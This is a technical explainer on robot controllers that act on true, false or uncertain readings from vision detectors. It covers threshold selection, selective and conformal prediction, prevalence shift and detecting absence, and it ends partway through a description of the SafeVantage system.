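# True, False or Uncertain: Robot Controllers That Abstain on Low-Confidence Detections, and What Their Safety Guarantees Establish

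## How a robot controller depends on what its detector reports

A robot that moves among people and traffic has to determine certain facts before it acts, such as whether a light is green, whether a lane is empty, or whether the block in front of it is the red one. In most designs, a detector judges such statements from camera images, and a controller chooses the next action based on the results. Engineers have usually built detectors to return only true or false, but a detector can also return "uncertain" when an image doesn't settle the question. The controller can then wait or look again instead of acting on a guess. This adds little code, but it changes what a designer can prove about the robot. It is easy to read too much into these proofs, because the detector can still be wrong when it returns true or false.

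### A robot at a pedestrian crossing

Yang, Neary and Topcu (2024), in *Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, worked through a small example in which a robot crosses a road at a traffic light. They asked the language model GPT-4 for the steps, which were to approach the pedestrian crossing, wait for the light to turn green, and cross. A second query returned the facts that must hold before each action and the facts that hold after it. For example, the robot must be at the crossing and the light must be green before it crosses, and afterwards the robot is at the other side.

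From these answers their algorithm builds a finite-state controller, a machine that is always in exactly one of a few states (here, roughly one per step) and moves between them by fixed rules. Each rule has a guard, a logical condition that must be true before the controller takes a given action. In the waiting state, the controller does nothing while "the light is green" is false. The guard on the crossing action is "the light is green and the robot is at the crossing". At every moment the controller receives a list of the statements that are currently true, and it treats any statement not on the list as false.

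Larger controllers of this kind are common outside the laboratory. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) write in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that the part of a driverless car that decides whether to stay in lane or enter an intersection is typically a finite-state machine. A naive version needs fewer than five states, but handling the awkward cases can take three interacting machines with more than twenty states each. The guards are also longer. In *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle and Hein (2024) describe a car that mounts the footpath to let an ambulance through. The guard for this manoeuvre requires an emergency vehicle close behind, no pedestrians or cyclists in the space ahead, no obstacle on the way there, and adequate visibility of all of this.

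A perceptual proposition is a statement about the world, such as "the light is green", whose truth the robot must judge from sensor data. The detector is the software that makes this judgment. Yang and colleagues used Grounded-Segment-Anything (Grounded-SAM), which takes an image and a phrase in ordinary words and marks whatever in the image matches the phrase. It gives each object it finds a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the score is zero if it finds nothing. A higher score means a better match, but the score need not equal the probability of being correct. On images it scores at 0.9, a detector may be right far more or far less often than 90% of the time.

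### What a proof about the controller covers

To prove anything about the robot, a designer first has to write down formally what the robot must do. This is the specification. A usual language for it is linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Two of them are enough for the crossing: □, read "always", and ◇, read "eventually". A formula is true or false of a whole run, meaning the sequence (in principle endless) of snapshots that records which propositions hold at each moment. The crossing robot needs at least these two requirements:

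- Never cross while the light is not green: □ ¬(cross ∧ ¬green).
- Eventually reach the other side: ◇ (at other side).

The "never" rule is a safety requirement and the "eventually" rule is a progress requirement, though Wongpiromsarn and colleagues call the "eventually" form a guarantee and use "progress" only for things that must happen repeatedly. A robot needs both requirements, because it could satisfy the safety requirement by never leaving the kerb, or the progress requirement by running straight into the road. A single snapshot of the robot crossing on red is enough to show that it violated the safety requirement, but no finite recording can show that it violated the progress requirement, because the robot might still get across later.

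A model checker is a program that tests a controller against a specification by exhaustive search. It needs both the controller and a model of the environment. In the crossing example, each state of that model specifies whether the robot is at the crossing, whether the light is green, and whether the robot is at the other side. The model's transitions define the possible outcomes of each action, and an action may have more than one.

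The checker then runs the two machines together. A joint state pairs one environment state with one controller state. The facts that are true in the environment state determine which guards hold, the guards determine the action, and the action determines which environment states may come next. Following these links from every possible starting point produces every joint behaviour the two machines allow. Three facts have at most eight combinations, so a controller with four states gives at most thirty-two joint states, which a computer can handle easily. The number of joint states grows much faster in realistic systems, and this growth, known as state explosion, is the main practical limit of the method.

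If no run of this combined machine breaks the specification, the specification holds for every run of the model. Otherwise, the checker prints a run that breaks it, step by step, as a counterexample. For a safety requirement, the counterexample is a path into a forbidden joint state, and for a progress requirement, it is a path that enters a loop and repeats it forever without reaching the goal. A model in which the light may stay red indefinitely contains such a loop, with the robot standing at the kerb, so a designer who wants to prove progress has to assume that the light eventually turns green. Yang and colleagues checked the crossing controller only against the safety rule, so their proof does not establish whether the robot ever gets across.

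Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a dangerous fault that this kind of search caught in Alice, a driverless car that the California Institute of Technology built for the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for such vehicles. Model checking showed that an early version of Alice's driving software could fail to react to an emergency-stop command. The software read the current command once at the start of each cycle, so it could miss a "pause" followed immediately by a "run", and the car would not stop. The engineers obtained a proof by adding assumptions, including that the software eventually receives every command, which they encoded by using a single variable for both the command sent and the command received. They then changed the car to put commands in a queue, so that this assumption would hold.

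### The gap between a fact and a report of it

In the crossing proof, the word "green" has the same double role as Alice's command variable. Yang and colleagues define the combined machine so that the controller's input is the label of the environment state itself, which means the controller receives "green" whenever the light is green in the model. A robot on a street relies on a detector, which the model leaves out, and nothing equivalent to the queue will make the detector's reports always agree with the light.

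Fränzle and Hein use a capital letter for the ground truth and a small letter for the percept, which is what the perception system reports. The system may report a waste bin where there is a pedestrian. Every guard therefore has two values in any given situation, one computed from the facts and one from the reports, and the robot has access only to the second. The robot does something it should not when the guard is true on the reports but false on the facts, and it misses an opportunity in the opposite case.

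In one of the street images that Yang and colleagues used, Grounded-SAM labeled a red light as green with a score of 0.4. A controller that accepted this detection as true might have started to cross. It would still have obeyed all its rules, and the proof would have remained valid, because it covers only runs in which the input is "green" only when the light is green. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write more generally that provable guarantees apply to the model, not the actual system, and carry over only if the actual execution respects the model. In a more recent overview, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) list noisy perception among the main obstacles to using these methods on real robots. They also note that once a designer treats the noise as random, the guarantee has to become probabilistic too.

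Fränzle and Hein write that in poor visibility, detection rates often drop below two thirds and classification accuracy easily falls below 90 percent. Human drivers, they say, average considerably more than a million kilometres between accidents that injure someone. The units differ, and one misread image rarely causes an accident, but Fränzle and Hein are surely right that perception has error rates orders of magnitude higher than the public will accept from the vehicle as a whole. How much these errors affect the robot's actions depends on the guard. A robot can conclude that a crossing is occupied without detecting every pedestrian in a group, but it has to be right about every part of the crossing to conclude that it is empty.

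### Missed objects, wrong classes and wrong measurements

Perception can go wrong in three ways, which Fränzle and Hein call existential, classification and state uncertainty. In an existential failure, the detector misses an object that is there. In a classification failure, it finds the object but gives it the wrong class, such as marking a red light as green or a pedestrian as a waste bin. In a state failure, it finds and correctly classifies the object but misestimates a physical quantity, such as a car's speed or distance. A guard like "the nearest car is more than five seconds away" can then take the wrong value.

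How a missed object affects the robot depends on which proposition the controller is evaluating. If a parked van hides a green traffic light, the controller evaluates "the light is green" as false, and the robot waits longer than it had to. If the van hides an approaching car, the controller evaluates "no car is coming" as true, and the robot may step out in front of the car.

Of these failures, abstaining on low scores mainly helps with wrong classes, and only when the wrong class comes with a low score. The detector gives a score to each object it finds and labels, so a low score can reveal a doubtful label, as the 0.4 did. A missed object has no score to check, and Grounded-SAM returns zero for a hidden car just as it does for an empty street. A high score for the label "car" is also no evidence that the distance to the car is right.

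### Why two values are a choice

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues use the textbook definition, in which a proposition is "either true or false, but not both", and give "traffic light is green" as an example. This reasonably describes traffic lights, but the robot need not decide at every moment whether the light is green. A designer who requires it to must pick a single cutoff for the detector's confidence score, and the controller then treats a score just above the cutoff exactly like a near-perfect one. The controller's input has a similar effect because it lists only the true propositions, so "green" is missing both when the light is red and when the detector could not find the light.

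Planning research calls this convention the closed-world assumption. *Efficient Sensor Management for Planning* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) explains that facts absent from the planner's model are false under this assumption, while under the open-world assumption they are unknown and the planner must use its sensors to find out. The idea of a third truth value is older. *Many-Valued Logic* (Marcos, Přenosil and Egré) traces the first explicit three-valued system to a short note that Jan Łukasiewicz published in 1920, and Stephen Kleene later used a third value for computations that return no result. Yang and colleagues, in work first released in 2023, combined the idea with vision-language models, which match images with text.

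Yang and colleagues add "uncertain" as an input to the controller and give every state one more rule, which tells the controller to stay in that state and take no action when it receives that input. Scores between two thresholds count as uncertain. The score of 0.4 fell between them, so the controller took no action and the robot did not cross on red. The safety proof for the altered controller assumes that every answer other than "uncertain" is correct (Assumption 1), and the paper derives a lower bound on the probability of a safe run from how often that assumption holds.

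Matheu, Damera and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks*, report that the vast majority of implementations of temporal logic for autonomous systems use two-valued logic and have no built-in way to abstain. They propose a system, tested on a simulated robot arm, in which a statement about a measured quantity is unknown whenever the quantity lies within a chosen margin of the boundary. This margin handles doubtful measurements, rather than the doubtful labels that Yang and colleagues handle with thresholds. A task can also be unknown because the robot has not finished it by the end of the period it is planning for, whereas two-valued logic would have to call the task failed. An unfinished task becomes true or false as time passes, but a doubtful detection may stay unknown, because a robot that stands still facing the same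 glare can keep getting the same score.

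## Turning confidence scores into true, false and uncertain

A detector that reports a single number can supply three answers if the designer sets two cutoffs for that number. Each time the robot takes an image, the algorithm that Yang and colleagues propose handles every perceptual proposition as follows:

1. It sends the image and the proposition, in words, to the vision-language model, which returns a confidence score.
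2. If the score is above the true threshold, the proposition counts as true.
3. If the score is below the false threshold, the proposition counts as false.
4. If the score lies between the thresholds, the proposition counts as uncertain.

Raising the true threshold usually makes true answers more reliable, and lowering the false threshold usually does the same for false answers. Either change widens the uncertain band between them, so the robot abstains more often. If the thresholds are equal, the detector answers only true or false. An empty result from Grounded-SAM scores zero, so it always counts as false, even though it can be weak evidence that the object is absent.

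### Thresholds from driving images

Yang and colleagues chose the two thresholds by running Grounded-SAM on Argoverse, a public dataset of driving scenes, and comparing its detections of crosswalks, traffic lights, cars and similar objects with the dataset's labels. For each candidate true threshold, they computed the share of higher-scoring results that were correct, which is the precision of true answers. They did the same for results below each candidate false threshold. They picked a true threshold of 0.45, where the precision was 0.983, and a false threshold of 0.2, where it was 0.975. Their bound on the probability of a safe run uses the lower precision, 0.975.

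The 0.45 threshold for accepting a detection as true shows how far a confidence score can be from a probability. If the scores were probabilities, a detection at 0.46 would be wrong more often than right. The precision of 0.983 is an average over all detections above the threshold, so a detection at 0.46 may be less reliable than that. For example, if 900 of 1,000 accepted detections score above 0.8 and are all correct, the other 100 could include 17 errors. The precision among those 100 would be only 0.83, but the average would still be 0.983.

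The figures also pool many kinds of object, so they don't measure how well Grounded-SAM recognises a green light, which requires it to identify the colour as well as find the light. Yang and colleagues don't report the answer rate, so a reader can't tell how often the model abstained to reach these precisions. They also used the same thresholds, and the same figure of 0.975, for a robot arm that removes red blocks from a table and leaves yellow ones. Their method assumes that the validation images come from the same distribution as the robot's own images, but images of coloured blocks on a table clearly differ from driving scenes.

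### The red light that scored 0.4

In the road-crossing example, the confidence score for the misread red light fell between these thresholds of 0.2 and 0.45, so the robot waited. Yang and colleagues write that the robot might otherwise have started to cross.

That depends on the single cutoff a two-valued controller would have used. At 0.3, the controller would have accepted the detection, but at 0.45 it would have treated "the light is green" as false, and the robot would have waited just as it did, because this controller does nothing unless the light is green. Yang and colleagues ran no two-valued controller for comparison. Their example shows that the rule works as intended on a short sequence of images, but it doesn't measure the improvement over a well-chosen single cutoff.

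The "uncertain" value matters more when a false answer also permits an action. If the robot may step out whenever "a car is coming" is false, the designer needs both true and false answers to be reliable. A single threshold can't ensure this, because raising it makes the true answers more reliable but adds doubtful cases to the false ones. With two thresholds, a possible car that scores 0.3 counts as uncertain, so the robot does not treat the road as clear.

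### Thresholds from the cost of errors

Yang and colleagues read their thresholds off a plot, and they give no rule for how much precision is enough. An older approach derives the thresholds from what each mistake costs. C. K. Chow developed it in papers of 1957 and 1970, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the form for two classes. Let p be the probability that the light is green, given the image. A wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs c. Answering true then has an expected cost of 1 − p, answering false has an expected cost of p, and the cheapest choice is:

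- true if p > 1 − c
- false if p < c
- uncertain otherwise.

With c = 0.2, the detector answers true for scores above 0.8 and false for scores below 0.2. If c is 0.5 or more, abstaining is never worthwhile, because a best guess has an expected penalty of at most 0.5.

Crossing on red is much worse than waiting at a green light, so a robot needs a version with unequal costs. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, uses a general solution by Yao, which yields a separate formula for each threshold. If right answers cost nothing, the formulas become:

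- true threshold = (T − U_red) / (T − U_red + U_green)
- false threshold = U_red / (U_red + F − U_green)

Here T is the penalty for answering true on red, F is the penalty for answering false on green, and U_red and U_green are the penalties for abstaining on each colour. The formulas apply when the penalty for abstaining is smaller than the penalty for a wrong answer and the true threshold is above the false one.

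Derner applies this theory to a robot that must execute, question or refuse a spoken or written instruction. For an unsafe instruction, the penalty is 20 for executing it and 2 for asking about it. For a clear instruction, the penalty is 1 for asking and 4 for refusing. If every instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot should execute when the probability that the instruction is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 0.95, and refuse when it falls below 2/5. The range in which it should ask is wide because the penalty for executing an unsafe instruction is so large.

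The formulas also confirm the point about the red light. If the robot waits in the same way after "false" and after "uncertain", both answers have the same loss whichever colour the light is. The false threshold is then 0/0, so the losses give no reason to distinguish the two answers. The distinction is useful only if the robot acts differently when uncertain, such as by looking again, or if another guard depends on the false answer.

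A cost-based rule gives the lowest average cost only if p is the true probability. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only when these probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice. One remedy is to search labelled data directly for the pair of thresholds with the lowest total cost. Another is to convert the scores into probabilities first. Derner did this with a regression fitted on 432 labelled household instructions. The resulting system had a mean cost of 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for a direct prompt, a prompt that stated the costs and an unguarded agent. It executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. In two new robot domains, its advantage was statistically significant in only half of the comparisons.

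Derner also found that well-chosen costs don't help if the confidence estimate is too coarse. One variant of the system asked a language model the same question ten times and counted the votes, which were often unanimous. After ten votes for "clear", whether the robot executed the instruction depended on a single constant that sets how much probability remains for the other possibilities. For two of the six model configurations, this variant never executed a clear instruction. These tests used text rather than images, but a detector that gives nearly all its answers the same few scores would probably have similar trouble.

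### A certified error rate among the answers

Minimising the average cost does not cap the error rate. Selective prediction does, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, set out a version with a guarantee for neural networks. A selection function decides, for each input, whether to pass on the classifier's answer. The error rate among the answers it passes on is the selective risk:

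selective risk = P(answered and wrong) / P(answered)

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to pose the problem. A designer can set a maximum selective risk and look for the highest answer rate, or set a minimum answer rate and look for the lowest risk. Safety requirements usually call for a maximum risk. (This literature calls the answer rate "coverage", a word with another meaning in conformal prediction.)

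A low error rate on a test sample isn't a guarantee, because the sample may have been lucky. Podolinsky, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Co-GLANCE*, deal with this in a system for a drone and a four-legged ground robot that search outdoor areas together. They choose a tolerated error rate α and a failure probability δ, and then proceed as follows:

1. Run the detector on labelled calibration images, and record each answer's score and whether it was correct.
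2. For each candidate threshold, count the errors among the answers that score at least that high.
3. From this count, calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate, using the binomial distribution.
4. Go through the candidates in a fixed order and keep the last one whose bound is no greater than α.

With probability at least 1 − δ, a random draw of calibration images yields a threshold at which accepted answers are correct with probability at least 1 − α. There is at most a δ chance that the calibration images are misleading and the threshold is too low to meet that accuracy.

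For finding people in drone images, Podolinsky and colleagues set α at 20% and δ at 10%. Calibrating on 126 detections gave a threshold of 0.5065. Accepted answers in the calibration data had an error rate of 7.4%, with an upper bound of 17.9%. On 30 test detections, the system gave a definite answer on 15 and was right on 12 (80%). Without abstention, 36% of the detections were wrong. The improvement is plausible, but three errors in 15 answers are compatible with a true error rate between about 4% and 48%, so this test can hardly confirm the guarantee.

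The paper's largest test of the procedure used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, rather than robot images. Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated a small model on 4,000 of these images and tested it on 6,000 more. The model committed to an answer on 31.6% of the test images and was right on 81.65% of those, against a target of 80%. The guarantee held, but the model abstained on more than two thirds of the images and still got about 18% of the rest wrong, an error rate that would be far too high for a robot at a crossing.

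Selective risk is also an average over all accepted answers, so it can be low even when the error rate for one class is high. Co-GLANCE marks areas that the drone can't see into and determines whether the ground robot, either robot or both robots should inspect them. It answered for 89.6% of 222 test areas, and 87.4% of those answers were right, against a target of 85%. Its accepted answers were right for 95% of the areas that either robot could inspect, but for only 78% of the areas that needed both. The 78% is imprecise because few areas needed both robots, but the guarantee doesn't rule out such a difference. A designer who cares about one kind of error, such as answering true on red, has to certify the rate of that error separately.

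A detector can meet any error target by abstaining on almost everything, and Podolinsky and colleagues certify no minimum answer rate. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, certify both the selective risk and the answer rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, their procedure either returns thresholds that keep the selective risk at or below α and the answer rate at or above a chosen floor, or reports that it found none. It also gives a lower bound on the system's net benefit after subtracting a penalty for each abstention.

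Selective risk is difficult to bound because it is a ratio of two estimated quantities. Yu and Liu avoid the division by assigning 0 to an abstention, −α to a correct answer and 1 − α to a wrong answer. The average of these values equals the answer rate multiplied by (selective risk − α), so it is negative exactly when the selective risk is below α. The procedure therefore needs an upper bound on a simple average and a lower bound on the answer rate.

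The certificate requires a minimum number of labelled examples:

n ≥ 32 · ln(32m/δ) / floor

where m is the number of threshold settings under consideration. With 20 settings, a δ of 5% and a floor of 50%, this comes to about 600 examples, and with a floor of 10% it comes to about 3,000. The 126 person detections in Co-GLANCE would be too few for a floor of 50% even with a single setting and a δ of 10%. Yu and Liu tested the certificate on large collections of photographs, not on robots. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, they could certify an answer rate 22 percentage points higher than an earlier type of bound allowed, but on another dataset, ADE20K, the earlier bound did better. They claim no protection if conditions change after calibration.

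### Sets of possible answers

Selective prediction promises nothing about the inputs on which it abstains. Conformal prediction covers all inputs, because it outputs a set of possible answers and can include more than one. Podolinsky and colleagues apply the following common version to the detections that fail their first test:

1. For each of n calibration images, subtract the score of the correct answer from 1. The result is large when the detector gave the correct answer a low score.
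2. Sort these values from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the tolerated error rate. Call it q.
3. For a new image, put every answer with a score of at least 1 − q into the set.

If the new image resembles the calibration images, the set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε. This probability is called the coverage.

For one proposition, the possible sets are {true}, {false}, {true, false} and the empty set. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) treat a set with one answer as a commitment and the other two sets as abstentions. They interpret a set with both answers as a sign of an ambiguous input, and an empty set as a sign of a novel one.

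For a single proposition, this version of conformal prediction is again a two-threshold rule. Suppose the detector gives "true" a score s and "false" the score 1 − s. If q is 0.7, the output is {true} for s above 0.7, {false} for s below 0.3, and both labels in between. If the detector is more accurate and q is 0.4, the output is {true} for s of at least 0.6, {false} for s of at most 0.4, and the empty set in between. A score of 0.5 gives both labels in the first case and neither in the second, so an empty set under this scoring is not evidence that the input is new.

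Coverage of 95% also doesn't mean that 95% of commitments are correct. A set with both answers always contains the right one, and an empty set never does. If the coverage is exactly 1 − ε, all the remaining errors fall on the sets with one answer:

error rate of single answers = (ε − P(neither)) / P(single answer)

If ε is 5%, no sets are empty, and the detector gives a single answer for 40% of the images, then 12.5% of those single answers are wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used conflicting formulas for this error rate, and that none was fully correct for the setting they studied. They add that a calibration set collected once, as it would be for most robots, requires a second parameter like δ.

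The formula also shows why *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) is appealing. The method aims to produce more sets with one answer while keeping the same coverage. If no sets are empty, the controller then commits more often with the same number of errors. Larger sets can also be useful when there are many classes, although for a single proposition a set with both answers adds nothing to "uncertain". In the CIFAR-10 test, Podolinsky and colleagues produced sets for the images on which the model had abstained. These sets contained 2.85 of the ten classes on average, with coverage of 80.5%. A robot looking for a car could use them to inspect an object that may be a car or a ship before one that may be a deer or a horse.

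In three years of work linking the two-threshold rule to Co-GLANCE, the group at the University of Texas at Austin tried to turn each confidence score into a guaranteed probability. In *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024) classified about 3,000 objects in 542 images from the driving simulator Carla and recorded 1 minus the score of the correct class for each. For a new image, they find the coverage level at which the conformal set shrinks to the top-scoring class alone, and treat that level as a lower bound on the probability that the class is correct. The robot looks again if the bound is below 0.7. Over 50 real driving scenes, looking again raised the average bound from 0.842 to 0.936.

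The number is useful for ranking images, but it is not the lower bound that Bhatt and colleagues take it to be. Conformal coverage holds on average over images and for a level fixed in advance, whereas they set the level after seeing each image. Suppose a detector scores half of its calibration images at 0.99 and is right on 80% of them, and scores the rest at 0.6 and is right on all of them. For a new image at 0.99, the method returns at least 0.90, because at least 90% of all calibration values lie below the relevant limit, but the true figure for such images is 0.80. The method overstates reliability on the overconfident half because it pools both halves, and confident mistakes matter most to a robot.

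### One detector at two crossings

An invented detector for "the light is green" makes it easier to compare the effects of abstaining. The figures below are illustrative, not measurements:

| Light | Forced to two values: true | Forced: false | With abstention: true | With abstention: uncertain | With abstention: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5% | 95% | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Green | 95% | 5% | 80% | 17% | 3% |

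Abstaining reduces the false-true rate, the probability of answering true on a red light, from 5% to 1%. It also reduces the share of green lights the detector recognises from 95% to 80%, so the robot waits longer.

The precision of true answers depends on a further number, the share g of images in which the light is green:

precision of true answers = 0.80g / (0.80g + 0.01(1 − g))

At a crossing where half the images show green, the precision is 0.400 / 0.405, or 0.988. At a crossing on a busy main road, the pedestrian light might be green in only a tenth of the images. The precision is then 0.080 / 0.089, or 0.899, although the detector and its thresholds are the same. Per 1,000 images, correct true answers fall from 400 to 80, while wrong ones rise from 5 to 9.

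| | Half the images green | A tenth of the images green |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of true answers, forced | 0.950 | 0.679 |
| Precision of true answers, with abstention | 0.988 | 0.899 |
| Precision of false answers, with abstention | 0.968 | 0.996 |
| Answer rate, with abstention | 87.0% | 90.2% |
| Error rate among all answers, with abstention | 2.3% | 1.3% |

Abstaining removes four fifths of the wrong true answers at each crossing. But a designer who measured 0.988 at one crossing and relied on it at the other would underestimate the error rate among true answers by a factor of eight. The error rate among all answers would not reveal this, because it is lower at the crossing where true answers are less reliable. Most answers there are correct reports of a red light. A certificate for selective risk could therefore remain valid while the answer that sends the robot into the road became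 less reliable.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect with real data, though from finance. They ran one detector of sudden price movements on three sets of dates and checked whether an official economic announcement had taken place on each date the detector flagged. Its precision was 1.00 on the set where 100% of dates had announcements, 0.91 where 82% did, and 0.18 where 10.5% did. Averaging the precision on the first two sets would have given an estimate of 0.955 for the third. The formula gave 0.177, using the detection rate for that set and a calculated false-alarm rate.

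A detector's detection rate can change from one setting to another. In Huang and colleagues' counts, the detector found 90% of the announcements in one set and about two thirds in the others. Their conclusion that the detection rate and the false-alarm rate carry over to a new setting, while precision does not, is therefore a reasonable starting point but not guaranteed. For a traffic light, glare or an unfamiliar type of lamp could also change the false-true rate, regardless of the share of green lights.

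The mix of situations affects calibrated probabilities too. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) shows on 30 medical image tasks that a change in how common a condition is can spoil calibration, decision thresholds and measured performance. Suppose a score corresponds to a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, when half the images are green. If only a tenth are green, the odds are multiplied by 1/9, and the same score corresponds to a probability of 0.31. A probability threshold derived from costs remains correct, but the designer has to recalculate the score at which the detector reaches it.

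The Argoverse precisions of 0.983 and 0.975 likewise depend on how often the objects that Yang and colleagues looked for appeared in the images, so a designer can't convert them to another street without the rates behind them. It is better to measure how often the detector answers true, false and uncertain on red lights and on green lights separately, then calculate the precision for each place where the robot will work. This requires enough images of red lights, because if almost all the lights in the validation set were green, the precision would be high however often the detector mistook red for green.

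## Deciding that something is absent

A robot can establish that a light is green from one good view of the lamp, but to establish that no pedestrian is ahead, it needs a reliable view of every place where one could be. Fränzle and Hein give the example of an overtaking car that divides the road around it into grid cells. An obstacle in any of ten cells ahead makes overtaking necessary, so detecting part of the obstacle is enough. Overtaking is safe only if the oncoming lane contains no pedestrians, cars or motorcycles. That condition consists of 635 separate statements about single cells, and missing one car can make the car wrongly conclude that overtaking is safe.

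Abstaining on low scores helps little when the controller must decide whether an object is absent. The detector produces no box for an object it misses, and the two-threshold rule treats the resulting score of zero as false rather than uncertain.

### A guard that lets the robot go if no car is coming

Suppose a robot is allowed to cross when it classifies "a car is coming" as false, using the thresholds of 0.45 and 0.2 from the earlier example. The invented figures below describe 1,000 images in which a car is in fact coming.

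| Detector's result | Images | "A car is coming" | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box scoring above 0.45 | 850 | true | waits |
| Box scoring 0.2 to 0.45 | 70 | uncertain | waits |
| Box scoring below 0.2 | 20 | false | crosses |
| No box | 60 | false | crosses |

With a single cutoff of 0.45, the robot would cross in 150 of these cases. Abstaining reduces that to 80, but lowering the false threshold can prevent at most 20 more crossings, those where the car got a low score. If the designer lowers it to zero, an empty result counts as uncertain, and the robot won't cross even when the road is empty. No threshold on the score can separate an empty road from a missed car, because both give an empty result.

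Real detectors miss many objects completely. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, ran the camera detector YOLOv8x on driving images and kept every box that scored at least 0.001. Between 11% and 18% of the labelled objects still had no matching box. Yang and colleagues don't state whether such objects count as errors in their precision of 0.975 for false answers. If they calculated that precision only from the boxes that Grounded-SAM returned, the figure leaves out the misses that matter most for this guard.

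Other safety mechanisms fail in the same way if a detection has to trigger them. *RAMS* (2026) describes a system that runs a small detector to save computing power and switches to a larger one when the small one finds a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. The small detector found only 24.2% of them, so the system kept using it in about 76% of the frames where the switch was needed.

The scores of the other objects in the scene don't indicate a miss either. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, checked a laser-scanner detector for missed road users in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. The detector missed at least one in 15.25% of 6,019 test frames. When they used low detector confidence to predict these frames, a frame with a miss ranked as more suspicious than a frame without one only 43.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. They suggest that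 frames with misses tend to contain more objects, so the highest score in the frame also tends to be higher.

### When an empty result is evidence

An empty result is evidence of absence only to the extent that the detector would have found the object if it had been there. Let π be the share of moments at which a car is coming, and m the probability that the detector returns no box when one is. If the detector never invents cars, then:

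P(car coming | no box) = πm / (πm + 1 − π)

If π is 10% and the view is clear, with a miss rate of 5%, an empty result lowers the probability of a car from 10% to 0.55%. In fog, with a miss rate of 30%, the probability falls only to 3.2%. If a parked van hides half the stretch where the car could be, the detector misses every car in that half and 5% of those in the other, so m is 52.5% and the probability falls to 5.5%. If the van hides the whole stretch, an empty result gives the robot no information and the probability stays at 10%.

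A robot should therefore label "a car is coming" false only if it has confirmed that it observed the relevant space and its designer knows the detector's miss rate under similar conditions.

The robot may have to check a large space before deciding that no car is coming. If it takes six seconds to cross and cars travel at 50 km/h, a car 83 metres away can reach it before it gets across. The camera must cover that whole stretch of lane, with nothing blocking the view. The robot can check this from the camera's position and a depth measurement, but a clear line of sight isn't enough at long range or in poor light, where a car may look too small or too dark to recognise. The designer has to use labelled images to measure how often the detector misses cars at those distances and light levels. If the miss rate is known only up to 50 metres, the robot can't justifiably conclude that no car is coming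 at this crossing.

When part of the lane is hidden, a controller that treats the unobserved as false drives on as if that part were empty. If it treats the unobserved as uncertain, it stops the robot behind a parked van until it gets a better view, possibly for as long as the van stays there. The delay is a real drawback, but the alternative is to cross without any evidence about that part of the lane. The full version of Fränzle and Hein's overtaking guard includes conditions on occluded areas with the same form as those on oncoming traffic, so a hidden cell can block the manoeuvre just as an occupied one can.

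Another approach replaces the negative statement with a positive one. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) built a navigation system that marks ground as safe when the camera has seen a permitted surface there, such as floor. For each cell of a map, the system divides the number of safe observations by the total number of safe and unsafe ones. A cell that the robot has never seen has the ratio 0/0, so a lack of observations can't by itself cause the cell to be marked as safe.

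A system can see the floor and still miss a wet-floor sign standing on it. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore add a function that gives the probability of detecting an unsafe area at each position relative to the robot. They use it to guarantee that 90% of journeys will be safe, provided the function is right. They calibrated the function from a test on 100 images, in which the vision-language model identified unsafe areas correctly 85% of the time. The system succeeded in 28 of 30 deliberately unsafe tasks in simulation and 13 of 15 on a real robot. These results are compatible with 90%, but there were too few tasks to confirm it.

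A designer can also train a separate monitor to recognise images where the detector has probably missed something. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that compares the internal signals of a YOLOv8 detector with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and rejects images where the two disagree. In ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people overall and 84.5% of those in the images the monitor accepted, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In images with rain, snow or fog, the share rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor from Yatbaz and colleagues, which tracks internal signals over several frames, has to flag 76% of the good frames to catch 95% of those with a miss. Such monitors can give a robot a reason to abstain when the detector's scores can't, but the detector still misses many people in the images they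 accept.

### SafeVantage and the coverage of a search

In *SafeVantage* (Lewis, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot moves through a house and answers questions such as "Is there a paper towel in the room?" with YES, NO or ABSTAIN. For each question, the system stores the views in which the detector reported the object, along with the camera's position and the object's estimated location. It separately records how much of the space the robot has searched. A view without a detection adds to this search coverage and leaves the evidence for YES unchanged.

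After a fixed number of actions, a logistic model estimates the probability p that the object is present. Its inputs include the best detection scores, the number of supporting views, the search coverage and the type of object. The system then answers as follows:

- YES if p is at or above an upper threshold and two views from different positions place the object in about the same spot.
- NO if p is at or below a lower threshold.
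- ABSTAIN otherwise.

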